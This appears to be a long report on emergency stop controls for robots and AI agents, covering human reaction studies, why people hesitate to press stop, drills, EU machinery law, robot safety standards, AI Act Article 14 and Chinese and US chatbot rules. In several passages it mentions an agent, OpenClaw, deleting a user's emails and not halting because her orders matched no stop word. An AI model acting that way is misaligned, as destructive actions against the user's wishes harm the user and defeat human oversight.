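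People's faces may show alarm well before they act. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, filmed five people as a robot made mistakes. On average, their faces began to react 0.02 seconds before the researchers judged the error to have started, and the reactions lasted about ten seconds. The start times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds, but the finding fits the dance studio, where people looked worried long before anyone pressed the button.

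A robot could in principle slow down when it detects those reactions. But the researchers' software detected errors about six seconds late, and people sometimes made similar faces when the robot did something right, so the method is too slow and unreliable for a stop. Many customers would also object to a robot that filmed their faces.

### Strangers and long shifts

Everyone in the reaction-time experiments knew where the button was and what it did. Bystanders have to recognise the button before they can use it. *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that most people who meet a robot on the pavement are bystanders rather than users.

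The reaction times therefore don't show whether untrained people recognise a red button on yellow, or whether a sign nearby would help. A company could find out fairly cheaply by standing a robot in a shopping centre, asking strangers to stop it as quickly as they can, and putting a sign on the robot for half of them. If 70% succeeded without the sign and 90% with it, about 60 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The testers should also ask those who hesitated whether they had missed the button or thought they weren't allowed to press it, because a brighter button would help only the first group.

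People watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them over time, often within half an hour. Psychologists have known this since wartime work with radar operators. Miyauchi and colleagues expect a similar lapse with enabling switches. Teaching a robot its movements can take a whole day, and workers concentrating on the task may forget the switch and gradually loosen or tighten their grip.

The laboratory tests avoided this because faults were frequent. Collins told his participants that the robot was newly installed and malfunctioned a lot. If a deployed robot does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, a supervisor who watches it full-time, for about 1,700 hours a year, would see fewer than two such events a year. It would be unrealistic to expect that person to react in 0.4 seconds.

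Shorter turns at the screen would probably help, and so would giving the supervisor useful work with the robots between emergencies. Airport scanners sometimes insert fake images of weapons among the real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. A supervisor's display could show staged faults in the same way, as long as any real alarm immediately replaced the staged one.

### What it costs to press the button

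The button operator in the dance studio said "sorry" immediately after she stopped the arm, even though she had done exactly what the team had asked of her. An onlooker then remarked that it had been very close, apparently in support of her decision.

Strangers may be less supportive. Han and colleagues describe how a delivery robot stopped on a dropped kerb and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off the road. She posted about it on Twitter, and the company briefly withdrew the robot, but other people accused her of "whining" because it hadn't hit her. Someone who stops a robot before it causes any harm can expect the same complaint.

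Users of software agents hesitate too, even when no one is watching. While OpenClaw was deleting her email, Summer Yue asked it what was going on before she told it to stop. Asking is natural when you can't tell whether an agent is making a mistake or doing something you don't understand.

At work, an emergency stop also means lost production. Herrmann blames expensive restarts for people's reluctance to use emergency stops. Decades earlier, Helander and colleagues made a similar argument about pressure to "keep the line moving". They use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people respond to ambiguous signals, to describe the decision of whether to stop.

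Suppose a robot makes an odd movement. The strength of the evidence is a ratio: how likely such a movement would be if the robot were dangerous, divided by how likely it would be if the robot were working normally. If we ignore any rewards for deciding correctly, a person should press when this ratio is above

*β* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*C*ₙ/*C*ₘ)

where *p* is the share of odd movements that are dangerous, and *C*ₙ and *C*ₘ are the costs of a needless stop and a missed one, as they were for ambiguous messages to a chatbot. Helander and colleagues add that people tend to choose a less extreme threshold than the best one. They represent the threshold people actually use as

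*x* = *mβ* + (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 1, people use the best threshold. If *m* is 0, they ignore the consequences of pressing or not pressing, and press whenever what they see fits danger better than normal operation.

For example, say that one odd movement in 100 is dangerous, a missed stop is as bad as losing 5,000 minutes of work, and *m* is 0.5.

| Cost of a needless stop to the person pressing | Best threshold | Threshold they use |
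|---|---|---|
| 500 minutes | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| 50 minutes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 minutes | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 30 seconds | 0.01 | 0.50 |

If a needless stop wastes five minutes, the person should press the stop button even when the movement looks ten times as typical of a robot working normally as of a dangerous one. But they press only if it looks less than about twice as typical of a normal robot. If they also expect a reprimand that feels as bad as losing 500 minutes, they wait until the movement looks more than five times as typical of a dangerous robot as of a normal one, and by then the robot may have hit someone.

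Removing the reprimand lowers the threshold from 5.5 to 0.55, and then cutting the restart from five minutes to 30 seconds lowers it only to 0.50. So once a restart is fairly quick, fear of blame matters far more than the remaining delay. The numbers are invented, and Helander and colleagues proposed the model as a framework for experiments without testing this part of it. Still, it suggests that a manager who has paid for a faster restart should also think about what happens to the employee who used the control.

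### What would help people press sooner

Managers can promise not to penalise anyone for a needless stop, and keep that promise even when someone halts the robot on a busy Saturday. Thanking the person in front of colleagues would probably be more convincing than a written policy. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker can pull a cord to report a problem. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem in time, so asking for help causes little disruption. The same procedure would work for a robot that is behaving oddly at a distance, but not for one that is about to hit someone.

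It isn't clear how much difference permission makes with robots. The participants in the reaction-time experiments described above had no manager to fear and no production to lose. A company could learn something by comparing how many stops and near misses it recorded before and after it changed its policy. More stops would be a good sign at first, even if most turned out to be unnecessary.

The person pressing the button also needs to know that the press worked. The dance operator doubted it even though the arm stopped with a clunk, and in a noisy restaurant she might not have heard the clunk. A button that clicks firmly and stays down lets the person feel that it has been pressed, and a light on the robot can confirm that it has received the signal. People who are unsure will press again, so a second press must never release the stop. Apps are a particular risk because one button often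 switches something both on and off.

Naming one person responsible for stopping the robot makes it less likely that everyone waits for somebody else. In the dance studio, the dancer glanced at the button operator, which suggests that the dancer was relying on her. But other people should also be allowed to press the button. One participant remarked that three people could each have a different stopping point, and it is usually safest to stop when the most cautious person would.

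A second person with a button may add little, because both people see the same robot and each may wait if the other looks calm. The dance team could reduce this problem with a rule that anyone may say "stop" and the operator must then press the button before any discussion.

The team also debated whether a robotics expert or a dance expert should hold the button. The dance expert is better at recognising an intended risk, and the robotics expert is better at recognising a faulty movement. I would give it to the dance expert during a performance and to the robotics expert during tests like the one that went wrong. A restaurant rarely has to make this choice, since its customers haven't agreed to take any risks.

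Drills should cover both the decision to stop and the physical action. Collins had each participant practise 20 stops before he began measuring, so that learning wouldn't affect the results. He evidently expected people to improve with practice, but since everyone practised, the experiment doesn't show how much they improved. A few dozen presses of the real button would at least have taught the dance operator what a proper press feels like.

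Practising the decision is harder, because staff who know it's a drill also know they should press. They could instead watch videos of the robot, some harmless and some ending in a collision, and press a button when they would stop it. Comparing the times would show who waits too long, and staff could then agree on a rule for when to stop the robot. Some drills should also come without warning, with the robot moving slowly and no customers nearby.

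The team should repeat the drill whenever the surroundings change. The dance studio had cushions partly for safety, but Benford and colleagues think the cushions may have made it harder for the resting dancer to get away from the arm. A drill with somebody sitting on them might have revealed this before the wrong recording played.

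## What do laws and standards require?

European law requires most machines, including robots, to have an emergency stop, but it leaves a gap for robots that only drive around. Most chatbots and software agents need no stop control. The EU has adopted a rule that mentions a stop button for AI systems, but it covers few chatbots and won't apply before December 2027. Standards are usually voluntary, though following one is often the easiest way for a maker to show that a product is legal.

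### Europe's machinery law changes in January

Directive 2006/42/EC still governs new machines in the EU. Regulation 2023/1230 replaces it on 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The law firm Baker McKenzie says machines placed on the EU market before that date must comply with the Directive. A restaurant that buys one robot in December 2026 and another of the same model in February 2027 may therefore own robots covered by different laws.

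*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) hardly changes the European Union's emergency stop rule. A machine needs one or more emergency stop devices that people can clearly see, identify and quickly reach. Pressing the device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, it must also trigger or permit "certain safeguard movements", which should allow a humanoid to sit down before its power goes off.

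Two kinds of machines are exempt from the emergency stop requirement. The first is portable machines that people hold or guide by hand. The second is machines for which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time or because it wouldn't allow the special measures that the danger calls for. The maker of a humanoid might argue that the second exemption applies because stopping the robot makes it fall over. That argument looks weak if the robot could lower itself safely instead.

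Some robots have a power switch but no separate stop button. The European Commission paper on the old Directive allows a switch that disconnects the power supply to serve as an emergency stop, but only as an exception. The switch has to be red, within easy reach, and of a type that can safely break the current. A battery button that somebody must hold for five seconds, like the AgiBot X2's, would hardly qualify.

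The Regulation's bigger changes concern machines that learn or move by themselves. A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If software performs its safety functions, the machine must also record safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. These records are only for showing the authorities that the machine complies, so a restaurant that wants to know why its robot hit a table has no right to them under this clause.

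Other clauses require each remote control to clearly identify the machine it controls, which should make it harder for a supervisor to pause the wrong robot. Designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" as far as possible. A job watching 11 robots all evening seems unlikely to meet that requirement.

### The gap for robots on wheels

Separate rules, not the Regulation's section on stopping and emergency stops, apply to a mobile machine's travelling function. A driver must be able to slow and stop a self-propelled machine, with an independent emergency device as a backup where safety requires one. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if it receives no validation signal within a set time.

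An autonomous robot has no driver, so it must instead work in an enclosed, protected zone or have devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or in some cases both. Read literally, the law requires an emergency stop for a humanoid's arms but perhaps not for a tray robot's wheels. This is a poor result for a restaurant, because an adult nearby may have no button to press if the sensors miss a crawling child. Makers can still fit a button, and a careful risk assessment will often show that one is needed.

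Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must also have a supervisory function and must not be able to operate when that function is off. The supervisor can use this function only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position. The European Union allows these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.

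That condition is sensible for starting a robot but odd for stopping one, since a supervisor who has lost the camera picture has more reason to stop the robot. Designers can avoid this problem by making the robot stop automatically when the picture fails. A supervisor who steers the robot through a crowd from another room would probably count as a driver, so the rules for remote-controlled machines would apply instead.

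### Standards for care robots and factory robots

BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) is the British edition of ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots. It concentrates on mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. It excludes toys, medical devices, industrial robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. The manufacturer and the supplier have to meet its requirements, which include a section on stopping.

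The standard is voluntary, but once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal and at least one member state has adopted it, a maker who follows it can presume the robot meets the parts of the Directive it covers. ISO has been working on a revision that deals with service robots more broadly. A buyer should therefore ask which edition a certificate refers to, and whether the EU has cited that edition under the new Regulation.

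ISO 10218 is the equivalent for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. It isn't meant for service robots that the public can reach. It could cover a robot arm that fries chips in a closed kitchen, but it would not cover a robot that carries the chips to the table.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards were lagging behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer looked at standards.

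### Is a dancing robot in a restaurant covered?

A robot that dances by itself almost certainly counts as machinery under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Regulation defines machinery broadly enough to include anything with a motor and linked moving parts that someone has put together for a specific application. It excludes fairground equipment and machines that move performers during artistic performances, but this robot doesn't move a performer.

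The robot fits the standards much less well. It is a 35 kg humanoid that dances in a dining room, so it doesn't fit neatly under the standards for personal care robots, toys or factory robots. The draft standard for balancing robots excludes places open to the public. BSI suggests that the principles of ISO 13482, the personal care standard, can be useful for robots outside its scope. A maker could apply them, but would still have to show by other means that the robot meets the law.

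An AgiBot X2 with only its documented controls would probably struggle to comply. A three-button combination on a game controller is not "clearly identifiable" to anyone who hasn't learned it, and an emergency stop that makes the robot collapse creates an additional risk.

At trade fairs, EU countries must let exhibitors display machines that do not comply, as long as a visible sign states this and the exhibitor protects people during demonstrations. Visitors therefore can't assume that a robot on display has a working emergency stop.

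### The maker or the restaurant?

Under European law, a robot's maker is responsible for its design, including the stop control, and for instructions that take foreseeable misuse into account. The instructions must explain what to do after an accident or breakdown and, where applicable, how to rescue people immediately and gently. A manual that only tells staff to keep their hands off a moving robot isn't enough. The maker's advertising must not contradict the safety instructions, so a video of a robot dancing between tables would be a problem if the manual requires a metre of clear space.

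The restaurant is responsible for how it uses the robot. The Regulation lets each country set its own rules to protect people during use, and EU workplace law separately requires employers to provide suitable equipment and train staff to use it. Only the restaurant can make sure that the waiters on each shift know where the stop button is.

A restaurant also takes on the maker's duties if it has a robot built and markets it under its own name, or builds one for its own use. It can also take them on by modifying a robot in a way the maker had not planned, if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the robot needs new protective measures. Fitting a humanoid with a heavy tray that makes it unstable might count, as might installing somebody else's faster dance software.

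None of this applied in Cupertino. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard for robots and relies on general rules, such as employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. That duty protects waiters but not diners, and spilled sauce would not count as serious harm. California also requires employers to have a written injury prevention programme and to train staff when new equipment brings a new hazard. The rule doesn't mention robots, but a restaurant could reasonably read it as a reason to teach every waiter how to stop the robot.

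Injured diners' main recourse would be to sue the restaurant for negligence, the maker over a defective product, or both. If the employee's account is right and somebody pressed "crazy dance" in a tight space, the restaurant looks more at fault. But a maker that sells dancing robots to restaurants should expect cramped rooms and staff who press the wrong button, so it may share the blame.

The voluntary American standard UL 3300 covers service and entertainment robots, so it fits the Cupertino robot better than ISO 13482 does. A restaurant can make UL 3300 binding on a supplier by writing the standard into the purchase contract. For industrial robots, the American national standard R15.06 adopts the 2025 edition of ISO 10218.

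### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Among other things, they must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

The article was due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days beforehand because standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as screening job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product must comply from 2 August 2028.

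Many systems will have more time than that. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling new units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 with no stop control could therefore remain on sale for years. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

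The Omnibus makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a robot, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission has to add health and safety requirements that reflect those in the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German occupational safety body, describes this as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. Until the Commission adopts the new requirements, the ordinary emergency stop rule applies, and makers can't know exactly what kind of stop they will need for the AI in a robot.

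The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that a company uses only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition clearly excludes software that picks the music for a dancing robot and clearly includes software that stops the robot's arms when it detects diners. Software that chooses the dance moves is harder to classify, because the maker may call it entertainment but a badly chosen move could make the robot hit somebody.

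### Why most chatbots fall outside Article 14

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly by their intended purpose, rather than by how much they can do. It lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The list covers a simple program that ranks job applicants, but not an agent that its provider offers as a general assistant, even if that agent can delete 5,000 emails and spend its user's money.

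A general chatbot can become high-risk when someone uses it for a purpose listed in the law. An employer that sets one up to rank job applicants may take on the provider's duties, including the duty to make it possible to stop the system. Providers of most other chatbots mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

The case for a short list is that oversight costs money and a chatbot that suggests recipes doesn't need much of it. But the list suits programs that make judgements about people better than agents that act for them. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent did its damage by running commands, not by deciding anything about someone's job or credit. Requiring a stop control for any agent that can delete, buy or send things would cover cases like hers. This shouldn't cost much, since most of the products in the AI Agent Index already had a documented stop control.

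Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require that a single action stop the system, that it stop within a set time, or that it stay stopped until someone resets it. It also doesn't require an out-of-band stop. OpenClaw's short list of stop words in February might well have counted as a "similar procedure", although none of Yue's orders matched a word on the list.

### Companion chatbots in China and the United States

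China has gone further than Europe on how people leave a conversation. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft required companion services to offer an easy way to leave and not to obstruct users who wanted to. If a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, the provider had to have a person take over the conversation and had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

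*China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) cites a CNN report that China has since banned minors from accessing virtual partners. The duties in the draft may have changed, so providers should check the wording now in force.

Human takeover is the most demanding of these ideas. Suppose that a service has 10 million weekly users, that one in 1,000 of them triggers a takeover each week, and that each takeover lasts half an hour. The provider would need 5,000 staff hours a week, or 125 full-time employees. These numbers are invented, but a provider facing similar demand might prefer to display a crisis line's number. A takeover rule probably also needs a maximum waiting time, because otherwise a provider could technically comply with five employees and a very long queue.

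New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. Both also require reminders that the companion isn't human, though California's repeated reminders are for minors. Neither law requires a person to take over or specifies a stop control. California's law also excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service. These laws therefore do little to help users stop a software agent that is making a mistaken purchase.

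### China's switch for a robot's emotions

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that robots would have to include a one-click function to turn off their emotional mode, keep indicating that they are robots, and get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact.

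The emotion switch does not stop the robot from moving. If a humanoid were swinging its arms at diners, pressing the switch might make it less affectionate, but its arms could keep swinging. Robots will need a separate emergency stop that looks quite different from the emotion switch.

The standard is also at an early stage. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December on the plan to create it, and the ministry still has to settle the final text. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists it as one of nine mandatory standards the ministry is planning for humanoids. Another covers mechanical safety and seems the natural place for a rule on stopping motion. AgiBot, the likely maker of the Cupertino robot, is helping to draft the ethics standard, along with Unitree and UBTECH.

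Modern Robotics & A.I. relays a reported proposal that companies should not put basic safety functions behind a paywall. This would help with physical stops too, since an emergency stop in an app that works only with a paid subscription would clearly violate it.

China's science ministry had issued separate ethics guidelines for robot research and development two days earlier. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers should provide for manual intervention and the transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operations. This provision is much closer to a manual override than the emotion switch. But the guidelines cover research and development, and a developer could meet the provision with anything from a physical button to a menu in an app.

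### How precisely the rules describe the control

| Text | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | Voluntary | A single action, a red control, and a stop that lasts until someone resets it |
| EU machinery law | Binding, with the Regulation replacing the Directive on 20 January 2027 | A visible, quickly reachable device that stays engaged and doesn't restart the machine when released |
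| ISO 13482 and ISO 10218 | Voluntary | Stop functions for particular types of robot |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted, but applies from 2 December 2027 at the earliest | A stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state |
| China's robot research guidelines | Issued on 30 November 2026 | A way to suspend, adjust or terminate operations |
| China's humanoid ethics standard | Planned | One click to turn off the emotional mode, with no effect on motion |
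| China's chatbot measures | Draft of December 2025, so the current wording may differ | An exit by button or keyword, and human takeover in a crisis |
| New York and California companion laws | Binding | Crisis referrals and reminders, but no stop control |

The rules are much more precise for machines, which have had emergency stops for decades, than for AI systems. An inspector can check within a minute whether a robot has a red button and whether releasing it restarts the motors. To check for a "similar procedure" under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the inspector would first have to decide what counts as similar.

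### Detailed rules or a risk assessment?

The best argument for detailed rules is that people need to find the same control on every product, including ones they have never used. A customer who knows to look for a red button shouldn't have to learn a new gesture for each brand of robot. If every maker chose the control that best suited its own product, the public would be confused even if each choice was reasonable. Detailed rules also help small companies without safety engineers and stop makers from gaining an advantage by leaving the button off.

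The argument for leaving more to a risk assessment is that robots differ too much for one design to suit them all. A rule that every emergency stop must cut the power at once would work for a floor-mounted arm but not for a standing humanoid. BSI takes the more flexible approach for personal care robots. It recognises that hazards vary between robots and asks for a risk assessment when a maker's protective measures differ from those in the standard.

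The weakness of a risk assessment is that the maker often writes it. A maker could assume a trained operator, a metre of clear space and a fully charged remote, and conclude that the robot doesn't need a button on its body. The mistake would go unnoticed until, for example, a restaurant put the robot next to a table. EU law makes such assumptions harder to justify by requiring makers to consider foreseeable misuse, but somebody still has to check whether they did so honestly.

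It seems best for the rules to standardise the parts of an emergency stop that a stranger has to use and leave the rest to the maker. Every robot among the public should have a stop that people can recognise, trigger with one action, and rely on to stay engaged until somebody resets it. The maker can use a risk assessment to decide whether the robot should brake, sit down or cut its power at once. EU machinery law already comes close to this for a robot's arms, and extending it to the wheels of robots in public places would close the most obvious gap.

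The same division would work for software agents. The law could require a stop that doesn't depend on the model, suspends scheduled runs, and shows the user within a few seconds whether it worked. Developers could choose how to build it. Writing a fixed list of stop words into the law would be a mistake, since OpenClaw had to expand its own list within days of Yue's post and a law would take years to amend.
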